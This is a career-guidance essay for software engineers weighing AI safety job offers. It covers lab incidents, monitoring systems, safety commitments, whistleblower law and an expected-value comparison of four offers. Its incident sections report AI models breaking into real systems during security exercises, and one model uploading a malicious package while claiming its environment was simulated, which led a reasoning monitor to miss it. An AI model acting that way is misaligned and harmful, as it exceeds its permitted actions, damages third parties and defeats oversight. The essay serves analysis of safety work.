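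How they spent their time is the part of a job people most often misremember. Suppose a manager said that 70% of the job would be monitoring for loss of control, but six months of tickets and calendar entries show that it was 25%, with most of the rest spent on launches for new customers. The engineer has been doing a different job from the one they assessed. But new employees spend months learning the systems, and one emergency can take up three months, so it makes sense to look at the plan for the next six months before concluding anything.

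### Tests that reached real computers

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises built by an outside partner. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. The incidents covered seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

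Several engineering projects could have broken this pathway, the simplest being a check that prevents an exercise from starting if its machines can reach the outside world. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Even a company with no interest in AI risk would want its test environments configured correctly, so this project does badly on the funding question, but it still addresses a serious harm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) followed up on the incidents, and the company has since set requirements partners must meet before running unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards.

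Anthropic also tested monitoring, another possible project, by replaying the incidents to see what its monitoring systems would have done. Its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. Another new set, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, caught the other cases but missed the worst one, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to treat the upload as harmless. Both kinds of monitor had a convincing theory of change, and Anthropic found the difference between them only by replaying the incidents.

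None of Anthropic's pre-release tests had combined mixed signs of whether the environment was real or simulated with a task that had no permitted solution. The company then built a test that did. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The lower rate is not clear evidence of progress, because the newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems.

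The company also had to revise its account of the cause. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they mistook them for part of the exercise. By September, the company had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and pursued their task recklessly. A written pathway needs revisiting when the facts change in this way. An engineer who had named only the misconfiguration as the weak link, for example, would have had to add the model's own behaviour.

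### A system for stopping jobs

OpenAI's *Control Room* is a central system that tracks, and can stop, the jobs in which models produce output on the company's research computers. The relevant risk is that staff notice a model doing damage but cannot halt it in time. OpenAI reports that the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

How much this helps depends on the rest of the response, which takes

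*t*<sub>detect</sub> + *t*<sub>decide</sub> + *t*<sub>stop</sub>.

Suppose stopping a job used to take an hour and deciding to stop it takes five minutes. If monitoring detects the problem within a minute, the new system cuts the total from 66 minutes to under seven. If detection takes ten hours, the new system cuts the total by only about 9%. Anthropic's January incident wasn't detected until August, so a faster stop would have made no difference. OpenAI has connected Control Room to its systems for detecting misaligned behaviour, and an engineer choosing between the two projects can ask whether detection or stopping is slower.

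One design choice suggests that Control Room has a purpose beyond saving computing power, which could be reason enough for a company to control its jobs centrally. If Control Room fails, it stops the models' output, so every fault interrupts research. An engineer who cared only about efficiency would more likely let the jobs continue.

A candidate can also ask whether Control Room played any part in a recent pause at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. This shows that OpenAI was willing to stop, but not whether Control Room helped. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that the July break-in at Hugging Face showed isolated environments alone could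 not contain highly capable models. Someone who builds sandboxes at OpenAI should therefore treat them as one barrier among several. For Control Room, a sensible sign of failure would be a job that keeps running during an unannounced drill, or the discovery of a job that the system doesn't track.

### A cyber range and a risk rating

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which people or AI models practise attacks. The UK AI Security Institute runs its own cybersecurity tests of frontier models. Suppose an engineer there is offered the job of building a cyber range. The hope is that its results will inform OpenAI's rating of how dangerous a model's hacking abilities are.

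Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI won't release a model rated "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A "Critical" rating also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Engineers who work on these evaluations can therefore name the users of their work more precisely than most evaluation engineers could.

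The company may reach its rating without the range, though. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had concluded by 18 August that an upcoming system, Astra, might have reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity. Later confirmation from a range outside the company would still be useful, because it would make the rating harder to lower quietly and give officials independent evidence. But the engineer couldn't credit the range with the safeguards. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework, so the engineer would have to check that the rating still has the same consequences.

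A range can also mislead for technical reasons. If nobody defends the simulated network, a model's success there may overstate what it could do to a real company. Once the strongest models take over the network in every attempt, the team needs a harder range to measure how much more dangerous the next model is. A sensible criterion for the new project would be whether its range can distinguish between models that the old one couldn't.

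### A research team that changed direction

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly tried to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

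His reasons read like answers to the second step of the procedure. Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so monitors that read only text may miss more. The company therefore needs tools that inspect a model's internal activity, and it also needs to investigate misbehaviour that has already happened. Both purposes have identifiable users. The team's methods also contributed to the September assessment of the Claude incidents, though Anthropic said they gave only weak evidence that Claude Mythos 5's stated beliefs differed from its internal state. Lindsey does not yet consider such tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

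Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to working on problems that directly block a good outcome, using experiments to measure progress. In FAR.AI's interviews, interpretability had been the most popular research direction, with six supporters and two opponents, and Neel Nanda had called it "big if true".

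The earlier research may have been worthwhile despite the two changes. It may have produced some of the methods the teams now use, and a strict six-month review would have ended it long before anyone could tell whether it was useful. But an engineer who joined Anthropic's team because it considered full mechanistic understanding the most robust route to safety would have to reassess the job. Software that records a model's internal activity is probably useful for both the old and new research, while a tool made only for complete explanations may have lost its main user.

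### Questions for the interview

These questions are about the project. The ones about runners-up and vacant posts belong in the same conversation, but they measure something else.

| Question | Answers that raise confidence | Answers that lower it |
|---|---|---|
| If this project stopped tomorrow, what harm would become more likely? | A specific chain of events, including the steps that other teams cover | "Safety is everyone's job here" |
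| Who used your last result, and what did they do? | A named role and a date, even if the details are secret | A publication or a dashboard, with no known reader |
| What would they have done with the opposite result? | A different action that someone had agreed to beforehand | The same release on the same day |
| What do you do that no customer has asked for? | A costly feature, or a threshold that sales staff dislike | Nothing, or only plans for next year |
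| What would convince you that this isn't working? | A number or an event, and a project the team dropped for that reason | "It's too early to measure", from a team that is three years old |
| When did your system last miss something? | A recent failure and the change that followed | It has never missed anything |
| Which other teams use your tools? | A clear answer, with limits on what training teams receive | Mostly training teams, or nobody has checked |
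| How did someone in this job spend last month? | Mostly the duties in the advert | Mostly launches, support and customer requests |

Asking both the manager and a future teammate the last question is useful because the engineer can compare their answers. Confidentiality can make a good project sound vague, but people who can't name a model can usually describe the kind of decision they influenced. An interviewer who admits that the team doesn't know whether its monitor works, and explains how it plans to find out, deserves more trust than one who admits no uncertainty. If neither the manager nor the teammate can name a harm or a user, the engineer should judge the offer as an ordinary software job, on its pay and what it would teach them.

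## Whether companies act on safety work, and how the job affects the engineer

A project with a clear purpose and a named user can still reduce little risk, because managers decide how much computing power it gets, who works on it and what happens when it finds a problem. Frontier AI companies have broken some large promises about these decisions, but they have also voluntarily held back models.

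### Two promises that didn't last

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Both leaders resigned in May 2024 and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled for computing power. Jeremy Kahn of Fortune, in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (2024), cited about half a dozen people who said that the team never received its share and that the company repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors.

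The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if the company's total later grew fivefold, the team's full share would have been 4% of the new total. An applicant who hears a similar promise can ask how many processors the team has today, who can take them away, and what happened to its last request for more.

Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and couldn't protect a large budget, so a new engineer probably couldn't either. The case is weaker evidence about small projects, because a monitoring service that needs a few machines doesn't compete with a product launch for thousands of processors.

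In its 2023 responsible scaling policy, Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It removed that unilateral commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME's Billy Perrigo that such commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead" (*Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, 2026).

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post later illustrated the reasoning with numbers. Suppose things have about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops advanced AI quickly, but only 60% if another company does. Anthropic would lower that chance by 20 percentage points if it stopped alone. The conclusion depends on Anthropic being that much safer than its rivals, which its staff are badly placed to judge.

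Under the old policy, an engineer who builds evaluations could point to a written consequence if the safeguards failed a test. Now the company's leaders weigh the same result alongside other considerations. They may still decide to wait, as they did nine months later.

### The delay of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he said no particular incident had caused the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

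Two smaller measures in the same essay may be more informative for a software engineer. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic had held back the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, and had limited internal use of one model until it had done more testing. In these cases, the quality of some engineers' work affected when a model was released.

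How much time the pretraining delay gains is less clear. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Lifland's modelling suggests that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks that is slightly too low. He expects a longer delay from another measure, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model for capabilities research. He estimates that if the company kept to this wait throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

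Anthropic has so far promised to try the 14-day waiting period only as an experiment. Safety, security and alignment staff could keep using the new model during that time, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). That would give an engineer on a safety team a short head start over colleagues who work on capabilities.

One of StanislavKrym's readers asked whether the announcement was safetywashing, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next weeks on later training stages anyway. Another reader answered that someone inside the company would probably expose such a public false claim. Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. Investors didn't punish the company, since its shares rose 15.9% that day, though other news may have contributed. So the delay doesn't show what Anthropic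 would do if safety were very expensive, the situation Carlsmith warned against relying on.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes the company's longer record as uneven. Sometimes it does the right thing despite near-term drawbacks, sometimes it doesn't, and sometimes circumstances force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see.

### Moving staff in both directions

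Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment and security work "for the indefinite future", in Rojas's words. It is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities team leads. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) describes this second group as moving during the six weeks, so some of them may go back. Pretraining engineers also have less to do while pretraining waits, so Anthropic gives up less work by lending them out.

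The effect of the transfers depends heavily on how long they last. By the earlier rough estimate of 1.75 hours per employee, taking 100 average employees off capabilities work for a year would slow the company by about a week, and taking them off for six weeks would slow it by about 20 hours. The true figures are probably higher, because senior team leads affect progress more than average employees do. The transfers would also add about 9% to a safety field of 1,100 people, if everyone did useful work from the start.

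Employers can quickly reassign people away from safety work. When OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team, it spread the remaining members across other research groups. In February 2026 it also disbanded its mission alignment team, a small group that promoted the company's stated mission, and gave the members other work. A hiring manager may sincerely promise that a job will be about safety, but a later reorganisation can override that promise. An applicant can ask where the people who were on the team a year ago are now, and whether anyone has refused a transfer and kept their job.

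### Pauses at OpenAI, and evaluators inside both companies

OpenAI has paused work twice this year. In August, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning after the break-in at Hugging Face, and in September it paused work again after a research model had unplanned internet access. These pauses suggest that engineers who detect failures can affect what a company does next, but they don't show how OpenAI would respond to a warning raised before anything had gone wrong.

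Both companies have also given outside evaluators access. In October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research, a safety organisation known for testing whether models deceive people. The four organisations can publish independently, although OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

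If a manager would rather ignore a finding, an engineer can also bring it to an embedded evaluator. ABC News reports that METR's researchers reviewed internal data and interviewed staff to estimate how fast Anthropic was improving its models. But evaluators can mostly just inform people. Amodei wants legislation to require such access at every frontier company. Until it passes, a company can decline to renew an agreement it dislikes.

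### The three dismissals

Talking to evaluators can also carry a personal risk. OpenAI confirmed on 9 October that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both accounts. The company said an investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It didn't specify the information or the policies.

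Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers wrote that he had been careful to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three also wrote that they feared the company's statements about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

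Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break an information policy while doing useful safety work. Without the details, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI enforced a reasonable rule or used it as a pretext. The dismissals didn't end outside evaluation at OpenAI, which announced the four agreements about a month later.

Whichever side of the dispute is right, an engineer whose job includes contact with an evaluator should get written answers about what they may share, through which channel, and who approves exceptions. A manager's verbal approval may not help much in a later investigation.

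### Shares and delayed pay

Employees at a frontier company get much of their pay as shares that vest, or arrive in instalments. On the day Anthropic announced its delay, its share price rose by $14.57. An engineer with 20,000 shares gained about $291,000, roughly the bottom of METR's advertised annual salary range. That engineer has a strong personal interest in how investors see the company.

Vesting also makes it tempting to put off leaving, because another instalment is usually due soon. Coxon left before any of his Anthropic shares had vested, but few people would find that easy. Even with vested shares, an engineer may be unable to sell them to cover rent while a newly listed company restricts sales.

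There are reasonable arguments for Carlsmith accepting equity at Anthropic. Shares can give an employee the money to leave early, or the employee can donate them. Refusing them also leaves other pressures in place, such as a high salary, friends at work and the wish to have made a good decision. But Carlsmith writes publicly about whether companies like Anthropic should exist, and readers have to wonder how much the shares affect his answer. An engineer who maintains a sandbox has less influence on that debate, but may still have to say whether a profitable model is safe to release.

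Promising to donate the shares helps only partly. A donor who cares about a charity still wants the gift to be large.

### How money and colleagues change judgement

Experiments suggest that people often fail to notice how conflicts of interest affect them. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues had pairs of participants negotiate over a $100,000 lawsuit based on a real motorcycle accident. Before negotiating, each participant guessed what the judge had awarded and could win a bonus for accuracy.

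Some participants learned which side they were on before they read the case. The plaintiffs' guesses were then $18,555 higher than the defendants' on average, and 28% of the pairs failed to settle. When participants read the same documents before learning their side, the gap was $6,936 and 6% of the pairs failed to settle. The participants' interests seem to have changed how they understood the evidence as they read it. An engineer therefore has good reason to write down an opinion of a company before receiving its offer.

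Professionals' judgment can shift in favor of whoever hires them. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes a study in which 139 auditors from a large accounting firm judged five ambiguous cases. Those asked to imagine that the company had hired them were on average 30% more likely to approve its accounts than those asked to imagine working for an outside investor. The clients were imaginary and nobody's income depended on the answers, so a real employer might have a larger effect.

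Disclosing a conflict of interest may not fix it either. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked some participants to advise others on the value of a jar of coins. Advisers who were paid more for accurate advice suggested about $16.50 on average. Those who were paid more when the other person guessed high suggested about $20, or about $24 if they had to disclose the conflict. Perhaps they felt freer to exaggerate after giving a warning, or expected their listeners to discount the advice.

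Colleagues can also affect whether an engineer speaks up. Solomon Asch's *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) reports an experiment in which 123 college students compared the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer. The students agreed with the actors about 37% of the time, although people judging alone almost never made such mistakes. When one other person gave the right answer, the students made about a quarter as many errors. Many of them knew the majority was wrong but went along in public, so the experiment is better evidence about whether people speak up than about what they believe.

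Evidence on the culture of particular workplaces is weaker. In *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry* (2014), Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel Maréchal had 128 bank employees toss a coin ten times in private and report the results for money. Employees who had first answered questions about their jobs reported winning 58.2% of their tosses, compared with 51.6% for the others. A larger 2019 study in several countries found no significant effect.

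All of these experiments were short, and none involved AI companies. But the danger of an unreleased model is much more ambiguous than the length of a line, which leaves more room for a financial interest to influence someone's judgment. Zarkesh's account of his own reasoning at Anthropic fits this. The public support that Coxon received from senior colleagues shows that some people with equity still speak out.

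Engineers at organisations outside the AI companies also face pressures. At a nonprofit where colleagues and funders all expect a catastrophe, an engineer who comes to think the danger is small may hesitate to say so.

### What an engineer may say after leaving

In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024), Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and to keep the promise secret. Those who refused could lose their vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, refused to sign even though he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth. After the report, OpenAI said it would not take back vested shares and released most former employees from the promise.

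Anthropic had used similar terms in some severance agreements. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said in July 2024 that the company had stopped using them and would not enforce existing ones. In both cases the company changed course only after people complained publicly. An applicant should therefore check the documents rather than assume that a company known for safety has harmless ones.

Before signing, the engineer should find out:

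- what happens to vested and unvested shares after a resignation or a dismissal, and whether the company can buy them back;
- whether any document, including a future severance agreement, forbids criticism of the company or forbids mentioning that rule;
- whether the confidentiality terms clearly allow reports to regulators and conversations with a lawyer;
- whether a non-compete clause applies. California law makes most of them void, but Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used clauses of up to a year for some staff in Britain;
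- who owns software or research that the engineer produces in their own time.

A few hours with an employment lawyer cost little compared with the shares at stake.

### Whistleblower protection

California has the most specific law. Its Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the act or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A risk counts as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously through an internal channel and update them monthly on the company's response.

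The act covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That probably includes an engineer who builds misuse monitors, but it may exclude an inference engineer who happens to discover that the monitors are off. An engineer who is excluded would have to rely on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which covers employees generally, but mainly when they report something they reasonably believe breaks the law.

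The other gap is that the list of people who may receive a report leaves out journalists and private evaluators such as METR. The list includes the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with authority to investigate.

US federal law protects AI workers mostly through rules written for other purposes:

- The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. Since November this has included Anthropic. A safety problem would qualify only if, for example, the company had misled investors about it.
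- Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, forbids anyone to use a confidentiality agreement to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to it.
- The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

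None of these clearly covers an engineer who reports a serious danger that is still legal. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill in May 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, to fill that gap. An engineer should ask a lawyer about its current status before relying on it. Federal politicians have also discussed overriding state AI laws, but Amodei opposes overriding most safety rules.

From 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the European Union's AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to violations of the Act. The directive covers current and former workers and job applicants. They can report internally or go directly to an authority, and if the employer treats them badly afterward, it has to prove that it had another reason. They may also go public in limited circumstances, such as when the public is in imminent danger or an authority has failed to act in time. The European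 AI Office has its own confidential reporting channel. But the directive's protection also depends on a suspected breach of the law, and a worker in London or San Francisco may not be able to use it.

### Preparing to leave before joining

Savings are the simplest protection. Someone who spends $6,000 a month and might need nine months to find the next job should keep about $54,000 in cash, not counting unvested shares or shares they can't yet sell. Savings don't extend visa deadlines, though. An engineer on a US H-1B work visa generally has at most 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country, and should get immigration advice before any conflict begins.

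It also helps to have two or three advisers outside the company, including at least one who doubts that the engineer should work there. They can compare the engineer's current views with what he or she wrote before joining. The engineer should share only public or personal information with them and take anything confidential to a lawyer.

The engineer should also write down which observable events would lead them to leave, preferably before the first shares vest. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. An engineer could easily explain away a personal condition that broad, because beliefs tend to change slowly and nobody has said what evidence would be enough.

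| Event | First response | Leave if |
|---|---|---|
| For six months, less than half of the engineer's time goes to the agreed safety work | Show the manager the record | The next quarter looks the same |
| The company moves the engineer to capabilities work | Ask for a return date in writing | There is no date, or it passes |
| Managers overrule the safety team's advice to stop a release | Ask for the reasons | They give none, or the engineer finds the danger unacceptable |
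| The company forbids a lawful report to a regulator | Consult a lawyer | The company keeps the ban |

Leaving isn't always the best response to a bad event. In a company with very few safety staff, one departure may remove the only person who would object next time. The engineer can therefore agree beforehand to discuss each case with the advisers within two weeks, and give them a copy of the conditions so nobody can quietly rewrite them.

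## A worked comparison of four job offers

Suppose a backend engineer with ten years' experience at a payments company wants to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe and has four job offers. The first is to run serving infrastructure at a frontier AI company, which keeps its models fast and available to customers. The second is to build monitoring tools on the same company's safety team. The third is to run the evaluation platform at a small nonprofit or government institute. The fourth is an ordinary software job, and the engineer would donate part of the salary.

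One sum combines the questions about replaceability, direction and use:

value of a year = work added × direction × chance of use + donations + career capital.

The inputs below are assumptions chosen to show the method. An engineer with real offers should replace every one of them.

### Filling in the table

One unit is the good this engineer would do in a year if all of the work reduced risk, somebody acted on it, and nobody else would have done it. The table uses the earlier figures for work added, which are 0.44 if the employer would probably fill the post anyway and 0.84 if it probably would not.

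Direction is 1 if the work only reduces risk, and −1 if it does as much harm as pure safety work does good. On the earlier rough estimates, an average employee's contribution to faster AI progress cancels about a fifth of a year's safety work, so the monitoring job gets 0.8. The evaluation platform gets 0.9 because developers might train on some of its tasks. The infrastructure job ranges from −0.5, if the engineer speeds up the company about two and a half times as much as an average employee does, to 0.5, if the company is so much more careful than its rivals that helping it lead does half as much good as safety work.

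The company will certainly use its servers, so that chance is 100%. The table gives monitoring a 60% chance of changing what the company does and evaluations a 50% chance, because the institute has to persuade people who work elsewhere.

The ordinary job allows a donation of $100,000 a year. Suppose one engineer-year at a nonprofit costs $400,000, including overheads, and the person hired is 80% as productive as this engineer. If that person's work has the same direction and chance of use as the evaluation platform, a funded year is worth 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36 units. Each year's donation funds a quarter of an engineer-year, so it is worth 0.09 units.

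The company jobs allow donations too. Anthropic matches newer employees' donations one for one, up to 25% of their equity, according to an employee who commented on Carlsmith's post. If this company has the same scheme, an engineer who receives $200,000 a year in shares can give $50,000, and the company will add another $50,000. The institute pays less, so the table assumes no donation from that job.

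Career capital is the hardest term to estimate. If a year on the evaluation platform or the monitoring team makes the engineer 10% more productive for the next two years, in work worth about 0.4 units a year, it adds 0.08. The infrastructure job adds half as much because it is less likely to lead to safety work, and the ordinary job adds 0.02. Experience at a frontier company can transfer. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* gives the example of Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute. But 80,000 Hours also warns that governments and independent evaluators may worry about a candidate's history at a company, especially if the candidate still owns shares in it.

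| Offer | Work added | Direction | Chance of use | Donations | Career capital | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation platform | 0.84 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| Monitoring tools | 0.44 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Ordinary job | 0 | – | – | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Serving infrastructure | 0.44 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.04 | −0.09 to 0.35 |

The evaluation platform job ranks first and the monitoring job second. The infrastructure job could rank third or last, depending almost entirely on whether it reduces or increases risk.

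### Changing one input at a time

The gap between the top two is small, and several modest changes reverse it.

| Input | Starting value | Monitoring takes the lead if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the institute fills its post anyway | 20% | above 41% |
| Chance that the company fills the monitoring post anyway | 70% | below 50% |
| Harm of an hour's acceleration, relative to the good of an hour's safety progress | 1 | at no value |
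| Chance that somebody acts on the institute's work | 50% | below 40% |
| Chance that the company acts on the monitoring | 60% | above 82% |
| Engineer's productivity at the institute | 1 | below 0.83 |
| Engineer's productivity on the monitoring team | 1 | above 1.16 |

The order of the jobs depends on the chance that the post is filled anyway. One good runner-up at the institute could be enough to change it. A fuller account of replaceability also counts what the displaced candidates do next. That raised the earlier figures to 0.65 and 0.90, which leaves the two jobs level at about 0.48. If AI agents could do half of the work in an empty post, the monitoring job would lead by 0.31 to 0.28, because the institute's advantage came from how long its post might stay empty.

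Taking a harmful job does more harm if the company would struggle to fill the post otherwise. 80,000 Hours takes high salaries and fast hiring as signs that frontier companies are short of talent. If the company had only a 20% chance of filling the infrastructure post, the job's total would fall from −0.09 to −0.29, assuming a direction of −0.5.

If an hour of time lost to acceleration does five times as much harm as an hour of safety progress does good, the monitoring job's direction falls to zero, leaving only its donations and career capital, for a total of 0.17. If acceleration does no harm, the monitoring job's total rises to 0.43, still just behind the evaluation platform. To come first, the infrastructure job would need a direction of about 0.75, which means that a year of keeping the servers running would have to reduce risk three quarters as much as a year of pure safety work.

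*The employer's use of the work.* The smallest change that puts the company ahead of the institute is a drop of just over ten percentage points in the chance that anyone acts on the institute's results. If that chance stays the same, monitoring needs a gain of 22 points to overtake the institute.

An engineer who is 20% better suited to the monitoring job than assumed would do 1.2 units of work there instead of 1. The runner-up's work stays the same, so the work the engineer adds rises from 0.44 to 0.64, or 45%. At the institute, the same improvement raises it by only 24%. Fit therefore matters most for jobs that somebody else could fill. A better fit also makes a harmful job more harmful, and Joe Rogero says he wouldn't want humanity's future to depend on his not being too good at his job.

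When the engineer can donate the same amount from the ordinary job as from the monitoring job, the ordinary job is better only if monitoring's direction is below about −0.23. Otherwise, they would have to donate about $400,000 a year from the ordinary job to match monitoring, or about $300,000 if the groups they want to fund refuse money from frontier company staff. To match the evaluation platform, they would have to donate about $490,000 a year.

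### How each side would fill it in

| View | Inputs changed | Infrastructure | Monitoring | Evaluation platform | Ordinary job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take targeted jobs inside companies | Infrastructure's direction −0.2; monitoring's 0.9, with an 85% chance of use | 0.04 | **0.51** | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| Help the most careful company lead | Infrastructure's direction 0.9; monitoring's 1 | **0.53** | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
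| Stay outside the companies | Infrastructure's direction −1; monitoring's −0.3; no career capital from either | −0.35 | 0.01 | **0.46** | 0.11 |
| Earn and donate | $500,000 a year from the ordinary job | −0.09 to 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.46 | **0.47** |

People who favour targeted jobs expect a company to keep a safeguard that costs it little, so they give a higher estimate of the chance that it will be used. People who share Dario Amodei's view of Anthropic mainly change the estimate of whether the infrastructure job raises or lowers risk. The two groups can agree on every other number and still recommend different teams at the same company.

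Rogero would give the most pessimistic figures for both company jobs. In *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, another posting of his essay, he says a company should be judged by whether it can notice that its efforts are failing and stop scaling until it understands more. He thinks every major company fails this test. If so, a company would go ahead with its next training run even if monitoring found something alarming, and would have a better excuse for the run if monitoring found nothing. His direction for monitoring could therefore be negative.

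The case for donating was much stronger when nonprofit staff cost less. MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagined a graduate who could earn $50,000 a year at a charity or $150,000 elsewhere. By donating the difference, she could pay for two charity workers. The same $100,000 would cover a quarter of the cost assumed here for one engineer, because nonprofits that test AI models compete with technology companies for staff. MacAskill also guessed that a donor could fund a charity ten times as effective as the one they would have worked for. That tenfold advantage disappears if the engineer already has an offer from the kind of group they would fund.

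### How far to trust the totals

A similar calculation from April 2026 shows how easily an input can be wrong. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026), written by a first-year university student, estimated that an early-career safety researcher did as much good as someone giving $5.1 million a year to charities recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell. It used a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe, which it attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety, but a member of Samotsvety later pointed out that the group's estimate was 25%. Hazem had used an AI model to find sources and probably hadn't checked the number. The result is roughly proportional to this probability, so the correction could raise it more than thirtyfold.

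Hazem would act on such a comparison only if one career came out about five times better than another. In the engineer's table, the evaluation platform and monitoring differ by a factor of 1.2, well below that threshold. The evaluation platform and the ordinary job differ by a factor of 4.2, which is just short of it. The table still gives the engineer a reason to reject infrastructure if its effect is clearly negative.

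Readers of Hazem's post worried more that safety work might do harm than that it might do little good. Michael Dickens wrote that people shouldn't start a career in AI safety until they can explain why some past safety work did harm and how they will avoid repeating it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that even useless work does harm because it distracts people. The calculation here counts unused work as zero. If an unused monitor instead did 0.2 units of harm for each unit of work, the monitoring total would fall only from 0.38 to 0.35, but a team whose work nobody used would have a negative effect.

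Because direction is an average, a value of zero might mean that a job has no effect on risk, or that it is equally likely to do a lot of good or a lot of harm. The table treats these two cases alike, but a cautious engineer would have good reason to prefer the first.

### Harm that a good total may not excuse

Suppose the infrastructure job's direction is −0.2. The work does 0.09 units of harm, while the donations and career capital add 0.13, so the total is slightly positive. Many people would still think it wrong to help build something dangerous and pay for safety research with the proceeds.

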